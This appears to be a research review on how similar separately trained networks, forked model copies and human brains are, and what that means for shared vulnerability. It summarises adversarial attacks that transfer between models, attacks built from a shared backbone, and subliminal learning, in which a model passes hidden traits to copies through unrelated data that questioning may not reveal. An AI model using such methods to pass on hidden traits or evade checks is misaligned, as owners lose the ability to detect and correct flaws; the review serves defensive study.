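D′ = 2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the largest is now about twice the smallest instead of four times. Two such networks would have the same nearest neighbors and the same spanning trees, while their CKA would stay below 1 however much data they had.

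The simulations matched the theorem, but exact agreement took a lot of data. No pair of networks ranked all the distances among eight test inputs identically with up to about 270 million examples, while 94 of 96 pairs did with about 17 billion.

The prediction failed for networks trained on CIFAR-5m. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives differed even in their nearest neighbors. Shi and colleagues adjusted for overall scale and offset, then fitted the best order-preserving curve from one network's distances to the other's. The theorem implies that this curve should remove all of the remaining difference, but it removed only 15%. For pretrained vision and language models, order-preserving curves also explained almost none of the differences between their distances.

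Changing the objective therefore changed the trained networks' representations more than the theory allows. These networks learned from far fewer examples than the simulations needed to reach exact agreement, so more training might have brought their representations closer together. But real minds will also learn from limited data, and a new objective can evidently then change which things a network represents as most alike.

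### Objective against architecture

Researchers who compare existing models disagree about whether the objective or the architecture matters more. *MOSAIC* (2026) examined models that analyze microscope images of tissue. Sharing an objective raised similarity by an average of 0.076 across seven similarity scores, and the effect was positive for every score and every group of models. Sharing an architecture had a smaller average effect, which was sometimes negative. Among four models with the same objective, only Virchow and Virchow2 had exactly the same architecture, yet on several scores they were less alike than the pairs with different architectures.

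*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found the reverse in general vision models, where architecture was the main predictor of similarity. Transformers formed a tight group even though some were trained on labelled images, some on images alone and some on images with captions. Convolutional networks formed a separate, looser group. The grouping also held on images unlike the training data.

The two results may be compatible. Models for tissue images are mostly variants of the vision transformer, so their architectures differ much less from each other than a convolutional network does from a transformer. Neither study trained its models from scratch with one factor changed at a time, and existing models that share an objective often share other things, such as data.

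How similar two models look can also depend on the test images. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that the training objective strongly affects whether models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on another. Similarities between models trained on images without labels carried over to other datasets better than those between classifiers or between models trained on images with text. A designer who measured the diversity of a group of minds on one kind of input could therefore misjudge their diversity on others.

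### What designers can vary

The table lists the measured effect of each source of variation in separately trained networks. The studies used different scores, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

| What varies | Measured effect on similarity |
|---|---|
| Seed | Very small. Each doubling of the test set lowered neighbor overlap between Pythia language models by less than 1% (Shi and colleagues). |
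| Data order | Unknown on its own. None of these studies isolated it, and the seed often sets the order as well. |
| Data content | Small to moderate. Networks trained on separate photographs could still exchange parts at a cost of about 3 percentage points (Bansal and colleagues). Similarity fell as data overlap fell, clearly in classifiers and weakly in text generators (Vu and colleagues). |
| Task | Similarity fell as task overlap fell, even with identical images. The trend was again weaker in text generators (Vu and colleagues). |
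| Objective | Moderate. A shared objective added 0.076 on average in tissue models (*MOSAIC*), but networks with different objectives could exchange parts at a cost of at most about 5 points (Bansal and colleagues). |
| Architecture | Disputed. It was the main predictor in general vision models (*The Triangle of Similarity*) and weaker than the objective in tissue models (*MOSAIC*). |
| Senses | Large. Neighbor overlap between image and text networks was 0.09 in a set of 256 captioned images and 0.009 in a set of 16,384 (Shi and colleagues). |

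Changing the seed, and probably the data order, is easiest but seems to change representations least. Changing the senses has a much larger effect, and changing the task has a clear effect at least in classifiers, but both also determine what a mind can do. A company that runs a million copies of a programmer needs every copy to understand requests, write code and find mistakes, so it can't train half of them for a different task instead. If the contravariance principle holds for such work, harder work leaves less room for diversity, because fewer representations will be good enough.

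The remaining ways to make representations differ are to change the objective, the architecture or any extra tasks a designer can add to the shared ones. A programming mind that also learned to read music and another that also learned chemistry might differ somewhat without being worse at programming. But Vafidis and colleagues' theorem suggests that extra tasks will help only if they depend on facts that the shared tasks don't already force every mind to represent. Narrow specialists, which Huh and colleagues exempt from their argument, could be more diverse than generalists. However, each specialist would be the only kind of mind able to do its job, so an attack that defeated one copy might stop that job entirely.

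## How alike separately developed human brains are

Designers who work with emulations can choose whom to emulate, but they can't vary the seed or the objective. The diversity of emulations of different people would depend partly on how differently those people's brains represent the same things, which neuroscientists can measure at least roughly in living people.

Most of the measurements come from functional MRI, which infers neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The activity of all the voxels in a region at one moment forms a list of numbers, much like an activation vector. But each voxel averages over many thousands of neurons, so two brains can look alike in a scanner and still differ in their finer wiring.

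### Aligning brains that watched the same film

Comparing two brains voxel by voxel fails for much the same reason as comparing two networks unit by unit. Large areas are in roughly the same places in everyone, but the fine pattern within an area varies from person to person. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, addressed this with a method they called hyperalignment. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and recorded 1,000 voxels in each person's ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps recognize faces and objects.

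Hyperalignment treats each person's responses to the film as a path through a space with one dimension per voxel. It rotates the second person's path, reflecting it if necessary, to bring it as close as possible to the first person's at matching moments. It then aligns the third person's path with the average of the first two, and so on, and finally realigns everyone with the group average. Rotation and reflection don't change the distances between points on a path, so the method can succeed only if people's paths already have similar shapes.

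The researchers computed the rotations from one half of the film and tested them on the other, to check that the rotations had not merely fitted noise. Given one person's response to an 18-second segment, a classifier had to pick out that segment from more than 1,000 others, using only other people's responses. The researchers also showed participants still pictures and had the classifier name each picture's category.

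| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Others' data, matched by anatomy | Others' data, hyperaligned | The person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

For the still pictures, a classifier built from other people's brain data did as well as one built from the person's own, but it had more data to learn from, so the result doesn't show that the brains are identical. The test is also coarse. Even after hyperalignment, the classifier could not tell women's faces from men's, which the participants could presumably do at a glance. The rotations that Haxby and colleagues computed from the still pictures alone worked for those pictures but not for the film. As with networks, a match on a narrow set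 of inputs is poor evidence of a match on other inputs.

### Aligning brains that saw different pictures

Hyperalignment depends on everyone having watched the same film, which tells the method which moments correspond. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did without this help, as vec2vec had done for text models. They used scans of eight people, each of whom had viewed up to 10,000 photographs up to three times, and worked only with photographs that no other participant had seen. Their method has four steps:

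1. Compress each person's response to a photograph, which covers about 85,000 voxels, into 128 numbers. A separate encoder for each person learns to give similar numbers when that person sees the same photograph again.
2. Group each person's vectors into clusters, and match one person's clusters to another's by how similar the clusters are to each other.
3. Use the matched clusters to guess which responses correspond, and find the rotation that best fits the guesses. Then use the rotation to improve the guesses, and repeat.
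4. Do this from ten random starts for each pair of people, and keep the rotations that agree with one another. Translating from the first person to the second and then to the third should give the same result as translating directly from the first to the third.

The second step is possible because unlabeled clusters can be identified from the distances between them. Suppose one person has clusters P, Q and R, with a distance of 2 between P and Q, 5 between Q and R, and 6 between P and R. Another person has clusters X, Y and Z, with a distance of 5 between X and Y, 6 between Y and Z, and 2 between X and Z. Only pairing P with Z, Q with X, and R with Y preserves all three distances.

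The researchers tested this on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that were not used in training. They translated one person's response to a photograph into another person's space and looked for the nearest match, which was the right photograph 78% of the time, against 0.2% by chance. Combining all the rotations into one common space raised this to 82%. The best conventional method, which learned from several hundred matched photographs, reached 89%, so geometry alone was enough to achieve most of the accuracy possible with matched examples.

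In the common space, 2.6% of the searches ranked the right photograph below tenth place. Translation between participants 1 and 2 was almost perfect, but matching participant 2's responses to participant 5's put the right photograph between fourth and fifth place on average. Some random starts led to poor alignments, which is why the fourth step is necessary. With only eight participants, the 82% is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 73% to 91%.

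Finding the right photograph doesn't require the distances to match exactly. Across pairs of people, the correlation between their two tables of distances averaged 0.63. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that all eight encoders had the same design and objective. They also acknowledge that they have not separated the encoders' contribution to the alignment from the brains' own, so part of the similarity may come from the encoders' compression.

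The researchers also tried to predict the brain vectors from four artificial networks. Even with matched photographs and a flexible linear mapping, predictions from the best network identified the right photograph only 51% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, since they used only each network's last layer and did not put the networks through the same kind of encoder. If the result holds up, a mixed population of emulations and AI systems would probably be more diverse than one of emulations alone.

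These results concern vision. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026) found the shared geometry concentrated in three parts of the cortex: the early visual areas, an area that responds to scenes, and an area near regions that respond to bodies and movement. Shared geometry is detectable only where the scanner gets a reliable signal, so the scans may have missed it elsewhere. They don't show that people are equally alike in whatever determines their loyalties or judgment, which is where Bostrom and Shulman expected attackers to look for weaknesses.

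### Differences that last

Some of the differences between people's brain scans that remain after alignment are stable, so they are not just scanner noise. *Hyperalignment*, a 2020 review of the method, reports that aligning brains makes the differences between people smaller and more consistent from one set of scans to another. Consistency improved in 82% of the small regions tested. Before alignment, two people's scans differ largely because the same information sits in slightly different places. Alignment removes that difference and reveals differences in the information itself, which predict cognitive differences, such as in general intelligence, better than the unaligned scans do.

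Han and Bonner (2025) split people's brain responses to films into components, from the few that account for most of the activity to the many that account for very little. They found patterns specific to each person across several orders of magnitude, and these patterns predicted how people behaved afterwards. Haxby and colleagues had identified film segments almost as well with 35 dimensions as with all 1,000. Much of what is individual may therefore lie in components that such a test doesn't need.

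People's judgments differ in fine detail too. In *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* (2022), participants arranged pictures of objects on a screen, placing those that looked more alike closer together. Their arrangements varied even within a single category. The best predictor of these judgments was activity in two areas deep in the temporal lobe, beyond the early visual areas where brains are so similar.

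One proposed cause of differences between people's neural representations is what *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes* (2025) calls a person's visual diet, meaning everything that person has seen. A kitchen that looks typical to one person may look odd to another. If this explanation is right, different experiences produce lasting differences in representation, even in brains that share a basic design. But these differences build up over a lifetime, including childhood, and may be hard to reproduce by retraining an adult.

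### Altered pictures that sway people

People share some perceptual weaknesses, since the same optical illusions work on most of us. The equivalent of an adversarial attack would be to use the wiring of one person's brain to compute a small change to a picture, then try the altered picture on other people. Nobody can do that yet, because there is no complete record of a person's wiring. Researchers have instead used artificial networks to compute the changes and shown the altered pictures to people.

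Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They first blurred the networks' input as the eye does, to bring the networks closer to human vision. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The changes were large enough to notice, shifting brightness by up to 32 levels out of 256. As a control, some pictures carried the same change upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but makes the attack ineffective.

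People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control, by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval from Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the attack than with the control. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane altered toward "dog", and people chose the attacker's answer more often than chance. By comparison, the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make them. With unlimited time, people generally saw the pictures correctly.

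Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether much smaller changes have any effect when people can look for as long as they like. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels. On average, participants chose the version that the networks rated higher 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the experiment, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

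The third of these experiments compared a picture altered toward one category with the same picture altered toward another. With the smallest change, people made the choice the attack was designed to produce 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to create the attack did so 85.3% of the time. Some participants may have been inattentive, which would pull the human figure toward 50%. But when people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even with the largest change. The attack slightly shifted forced choices between near-identical pictures and rarely changed what people thought they were seeing. If a million people each made one such choice, about 520,000 would choose as the attacker intended instead of 500,000, which could matter in a close vote but wouldn't disable the population.

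Some of the pictures also swayed separate groups of participants, so different people share part of this small weakness. Networks with two quite different architectures produced pictures that influenced human choices, and Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images. If so, the weakness comes from the visual world, and changing a mind's architecture might not remove it.

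Other evidence for a shared weakness is more doubtful. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess the label a machine would give images designed to fool it, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak, varied a good deal between people, and fell nearly to chance once they controlled for clues such as color and for the choice of answers offered. This criticism applies less to the side-by-side experiments, where the changes were too subtle to provide an obvious clue.

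The small effects may reflect the limits of the attacks more than the robustness of people. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons why people with unlimited time resisted the attacks. The brain's many feedback connections, which those networks lacked, might make it more robust. Or people might be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures, which an attacker can't find by studying networks of that kind. One experiment that Veerabadran and colleagues describe gives some support to the second possibility. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, though the changes were not subtle.

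An emulation would settle the question, because anyone with a copy could compute attacks from the brain itself. If the second explanation is right, these attacks could be far stronger than those in these experiments, and they might also work on emulations of other people, because different people's visual systems have similar geometry. This is speculation, but it means the 52% can't be taken as an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

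### Many people or many copies of one

All of these studies compare different people, so they are evidence about emulations made from many different people, not about how alike copies of one person would be. Two people differ partly because they have different genes and have spent decades looking at different things. Copies of one adult would have the same genes and the same past, and would differ only in what happened to them after the copying, so they would start out far more alike than any two participants in these studies.

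Repeated scans of one participant show how stable a single brain is and how noisy the scanner is, but not how much two copies would diverge after living separate lives. Yet Shulman and Hanson both expected cheap copying to produce many copies of one person.

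## Copies trained further from a common starting point

Researchers can copy a neural network, train the copies separately, and measure how far apart they end up. Of the networks researchers have compared, these copies are the closest analogue to copies of a person's mind, which nobody can make yet. Researchers can also vary when they copy the network, which greatly affects how much the copies diverge.

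### Forking a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, forked image classifiers at many different points in training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network from random starting weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images.
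4. Blend the two finished networks in varying proportions, and measure the error of each blend.

A blend takes a share α of each weight from one copy and the rest from the other. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blends form a straight line from one copy to the other. The error barrier is the worst error along that line minus the average error of the two copies:

barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − (E(W₁) + E(W₂)) / 2

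Here W₁ and W₂ are the copies' weights, E is the share of images that a network mislabels, and the maximum is over all values of α. Suppose the copies mislabel 8% and 10% of images, an average of 9%. The barrier is 60 − 9 = 51 percentage points if the worst blend mislabels 60%, and 1 point if it mislabels 10%.

Frankle and colleagues tested 30 blends of each pair and counted a barrier below 2 points as no barrier. Two copies with no barrier between them are in the same loss basin, a region of weight settings that perform well and can be joined by a straight line without a rise in error.

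Two networks can behave identically even if there is a barrier between them. For example, networks A and B could give the same answers, with A's output being its first unit minus its second and B's being its second minus its first. In a half-and-half blend of their weights, these rules cancel out, so the output is 0 for every photograph.

The table shows how much of its training each network needed before its copies reliably ended up in one basin.

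| Network | Images | Share of training before the fork |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies were forked before any training, the worst blends of every network except LeNet did no better than guessing. The percentages are error rates on new images. On the training images, the ResNet-50 copies had to be forked later to avoid a barrier, and the Inception-v3 copies still had one at the latest fork tested.

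In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, whether copies ended up in the same basin depended on the state of the network when it was copied, not on how much training remained. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving every copy a full-length training run after the fork, so that late forks had as much time to separate as early ones. The barriers between copies were the same as when late forks had less training.

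Networks trained from different seeds usually end up in separate basins too. Earlier researchers had found curved low-error paths between such networks, but the straight lines between them crossed regions of high error. Copies that split before any training resemble separately trained networks in this respect, but copies that split late in training do not.

Copies that fork late enough to stay in the same loss basin can still move far apart within it. Two ResNet-20 copies forked 3% of the way through training ended up separated by more than half the distance a network moves over its entire training.

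These copies differed only in the order and random alteration of their images. A designer of diverse minds would vary the training much more. Frankle and colleagues mention one earlier experiment in which Nagarajan and Kolter trained small networks from the same starting weights on separate sets of handwritten digits. Straight low-error lines joined those networks too. But digits are an easy case, since even the LeNet copies that forked before any training ended up in one basin.

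### How small a change sends copies apart

Random data order disturbs the copies at every step, so it can't show how large a disturbance at a given moment is needed to make them diverge. To test this in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly changed one copy's weights at the fork. They then trained both copies on the same images in the same order, so that the initial change was the only difference.

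Before training, changing a single weight in ResNet-20 was enough to put the copies in different basins. By 0.5% of the way through training, equally small changes produced much lower barriers between them. After the halfway point, only a very large change, about a tenth the size of the random starting weights, produced any barrier.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their units, which would make the early barriers as harmless as the one between A and B. They searched for the reordering that best matched one copy to the other. It didn't lower the barriers at all, although the same method partly lowers barriers between networks from different seeds. They concluded that the copies had probably learned different functions, though a better matching method might still find a correspondence. Copies that separated earlier, or after a larger change, also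 had less similar representations, as measured by a version of CKA.

A wide, shallow network, larger batches of images and a more gradual start to training all kept the copies closer together, while weight decay and the popular training method Adam made them separate more easily. None of the settings tested removed the initial sensitivity completely.

Forking copies early in training would save little compute. If copied minds behave like ResNet-50, they have to separate within the first 20% of training to end up in different basins. Each copy then has to be trained separately for at least the remaining 80%, so a thousand copies would take at least as much compute as 800 full training runs. Forking a finished network avoids nearly all of this training, but in these image classifiers it usually leaves the copies in one basin.

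Language models don't follow this pattern as reliably. Kwok and colleagues forked versions of BERT that had received different amounts of general training, then fine-tuned the copies on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the barriers were highest between copies of the version with the most general training. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. Juneja and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary random noise can send fine-tuned copies of a language model into different basins. If future AI minds resemble language models more than image classifiers, late forking may produce more variety than the ResNet results suggest.

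An emulation of an adult would presumably be more like a network copied late in training than one copied early, because the brain has already done most of its early learning. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured anything like a loss basin in a brain.

### What a shared basin leaves open

A shared basin shows that blends of two copies perform well, but it doesn't prove that the copies work by the same mechanisms. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that two copies classified differently. For their ordinary networks, this number was about the same whether the copies had separated early and ended in different basins or separated late and shared one, and it had no visible relationship to the barrier.

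The result was different for networks with most of their weights deleted. In these ResNet-20 networks, early forks disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images and late forks on about 350. The late forks' better accuracy explains only part of the drop, because the early forks disagreed on half as many images as their error rates allowed, and the late forks on about a fifth as many.

Representations can differ even between copies in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues found some difference, measured with their version of CKA, between copies with no barrier between them.

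*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) repeated the forking experiment and also measured curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move slightly. Along the line between the weights of two copies forked late in training, the error stayed nearly flat, but the curvature rose toward the middle. Random noise in training pushes a network away from sharply curved regions, so one copy is very unlikely to drift across to the other's end of the line. This curvature barrier persisted in later forks than the error barrier did. Differences that varied training creates between copies in the same basin might therefore last.

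However, Di Carlo and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues as some evidence that networks in the same basin generalize to new inputs in similar ways. A network's basin may be a useful but inconclusive clue to how it works.

Whether two copies share a loss basin or have a barrier between them is weak evidence of whether the same attack will fool both. A and B have a barrier between them, yet the same altered photograph fools both. Two copies that forked late in training might mislabel different ordinary photographs and still be vulnerable to the same attack. Testing for shared vulnerabilities requires building attacks against one copy and trying them on another.

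### Attacks on models tuned from one backbone

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, ran this test on 352 image classifiers that they fine-tuned from 21 public backbones, which are pretrained networks that people download and fine-tune for their own purposes. In about 20,000 comparisons, they built an attack on one classifier and tried it on another with the same backbone.

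For the median backbone, the targets mislabeled 56% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, 78% on CIFAR-100, 47% on a set of pet photographs and 27% on a set of flowers. These figures include images that the target would have mislabeled anyway, so they overstate the effect of the attacks. Some of the highest error rates are no higher than random guessing would produce. For example, models tuned from one AlexNet backbone mislabeled 99% of the CIFAR-100 images, as would random guesses among 100 categories.

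How well attacks built on a sibling worked depended most on how the owner had fine-tuned the target. They worked nearly as well as attacks built on the target itself when the owner had trained only the final layers, but much less well when the owner had retrained all the weights. Extensive retraining therefore seems to give some protection, and light fine-tuning very little.

Arakelyan and colleagues also built an attack from the backbone alone. They altered each image to make the backbone's representation of it point in as different a direction as possible from that of the original image. This simple attack outperformed most attacks built on siblings and came close to attacks with full access to the target. It also beat an attack that only sends images to the target and observes its answers, but the researchers limited that attack to ten tries per image. If forked minds behave like these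 classifiers, anyone who obtains the common ancestor could prepare attacks on all its descendants without knowing how their owners had trained them.

Every source and target in this study shared a backbone, so the study can't show how much the common ancestor contributed. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared more varied pairs. They trained 60 detectors of fake faces, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. They altered 2,000 fake images so that one detector judged them real, then tried the altered images on the other 59.

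The two attack methods were AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and CW–EOT, which is designed to keep working when someone slightly rotates, shifts or rescales the image. On average, 7% of the AutoAttack images and 20% of the CW–EOT images fooled another detector. The table shows how many percentage points more often an attack succeeded when the two detectors had something in common, with the other factors held fixed.

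| What the detectors share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of fakes used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Later training on fakes evidently did not erase the vulnerabilities that came from pretraining. But two detectors with the same kind of pretraining didn't necessarily start as copies of one network. A convolutional network and a transformer can both be pretrained on ImageNet, but neither can start from the other's weights. Only detectors that share both an architecture and a kind of pretraining could have started as copies, and none of the four comparisons is limited to such detectors. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so we can't tell how much chance affected the results.

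An attacker with many detectors to practice on did far better than the averages suggest. At least one attack built on the other detectors fooled the target for 96% of the fakes. The figure was still 64% when the attacker couldn't use any detector that shared the target's architecture or its full set of training fakes. A population of varied minds could resist most single attacks and still be vulnerable to someone with enough of those minds to practice on.

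### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Copies can also acquire flaws from one another after they fork. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before fine-tuning.

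Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on a common starting point. Suppose that giving the teacher a preference for cats raises one weight that also affects the numbers it writes. A student copied from the same model will raise the same weight as it learns to produce those numbers, and so become more likely to express that preference. In a network trained from another seed, the corresponding weight would probably do something else. Real models spread such a change over many weights, but the same explanation applies.

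Their experiments seemed to fit this. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trait passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. If that were a strict rule, traits could pass this way between forks but not between separately trained minds.

### Is it an artifact of one fine-tuning method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. A setting called the rank controls how large those additions can be.

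In experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weaker at very low or high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. One group of student models learned from numbers written by a teacher model that favored wolves, under a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behavior dependably.

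The argument about rank has not held up well. A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026), reproduced the earlier pattern in the same model by using one learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the trait passed even at the lowest ranks with 10,000 examples. The highest ranks needed more examples, but with 250,000 the trait passed at every rank. As the number of examples grew toward a million, full fine-tuning approached the same strength. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times worked less well than using about 26,000 different ones twice.

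Feng did not test the dependence on system prompts, but later work supports it. Vo and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls and passed it down through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on numbers from the generation before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, since the researchers chose two of the three lines partly for how many of their teachers' answers passed the numbers-only filter.

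When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation copies stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' on every test question. The researchers then added a tenth-generation copy's shift, measured under the default prompt, to the original model's activations. The original model began to mention owls even without the system prompt. A copy can therefore keep a trait that does not appear in its behavior, and an owner who checked copies only by questioning them could miss it.

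### How much a common ancestor matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that subliminal learning does not require a common starting point. They used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families whose starting weights, data order and training text differed in known ways. They also observed the effect under full fine-tuning, which is further evidence against the LoRA explanation.

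They tested each kind of pair many times with different training settings. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. By chance, this share would rarely exceed about 6%. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students, in percentage points.

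| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
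| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

These rows directly compare forks with separately trained networks. A teacher and student made from the same trained model are late forks. Models that share only their starting weights were forked before any training, and the rest were trained separately. In both families, late forks passed on the trait far more often and more strongly than any other pairs. Sharing only the starting weights helped transmission in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo. The trait even passed between Pythia and OLMo models, where 14% of students exceeded every control.

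The trait may pass between unrelated models partly because the signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect between copies of the same model. A student might pick up a pattern this simple even if it has little in common with its teacher internally. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% of the effect survived, so more of the signal there must come from how the numbers follow one another or relate to the question.

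The advantage of a common ancestor disappeared under another method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word or piece of a word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had more influence than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

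This channel is less hidden than lists of numbers because the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next word, including animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, removing animal names sharply reduced the effect between copies of one model and nearly eliminated it between a small Pythia model and a larger one.

Most of these experiments used very small models and harmless preferences, mainly for animals and a few for trees and colors. In the Pythia models, the strongest results between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. The evidence doesn't yet show that a serious flaw, such as disloyalty, would spread as easily among large models.

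If it did, training forks differently would not be enough to keep them different. Copies that later learned from each other's work could pick up each other's flaws, even if their owner had removed every visible trace of them from the data. Separately trained minds would be harder to influence through such data, but they would have little extra protection if they learned directly from each other's output probabilities. An owner who wanted to preserve diversity would have to control what the copies learn from one another for as long as they keep learning.

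## Attacks that carry over from one network to another

Researchers can build an attack on one network (the source) and try it on another (the target). This tests the argument's second and third links, common weakness and transfer, together. Most of these tests have used image classifiers.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, trace the discovery of transfer to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, one of the first on adversarial examples in neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that an altered picture that fooled one network could also fool others with different architectures and training data. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because they line up closely with a network's weights. Two years later, Liu and colleagues found that this explanation did not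 hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

### Fragile features in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the weakness comes largely from the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. A classifier trained for accuracy will use any feature that helps it predict the label, even one that people can't see. Some of these features are robust, meaning that small changes to the pixels can't reverse them. Others predict the label well on ordinary pictures but are fragile, so an attacker can reverse them with changes too small to notice.

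To make this exact, let the label y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and scale each feature f so that it averages 0 with a variance of 1. Then

usefulness = E[y × f(x)]

usefulness under attack = E[min y × f(x + δ)]

where E is the average over all pictures x, and the minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. A robust feature is still useful under attack. A fragile feature has positive usefulness on ordinary pictures and negative usefulness under attack.

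Suppose ear shape and a faint texture each take the value 1 or −1, and each matches the label in 80% of pictures. Both have a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If small pixel changes can make the ear shape mismatch the label in another 5% of pictures, its usefulness under attack is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If they can make the texture mismatch the label in every picture, its usefulness under attack is −1. Training for accuracy alone does not favor the ear shape over the texture.

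This would explain transfer, because networks trained on the same kind of pictures would tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist with an unusual training set:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly, so that an ordinary trained network labels the picture "cat".
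3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
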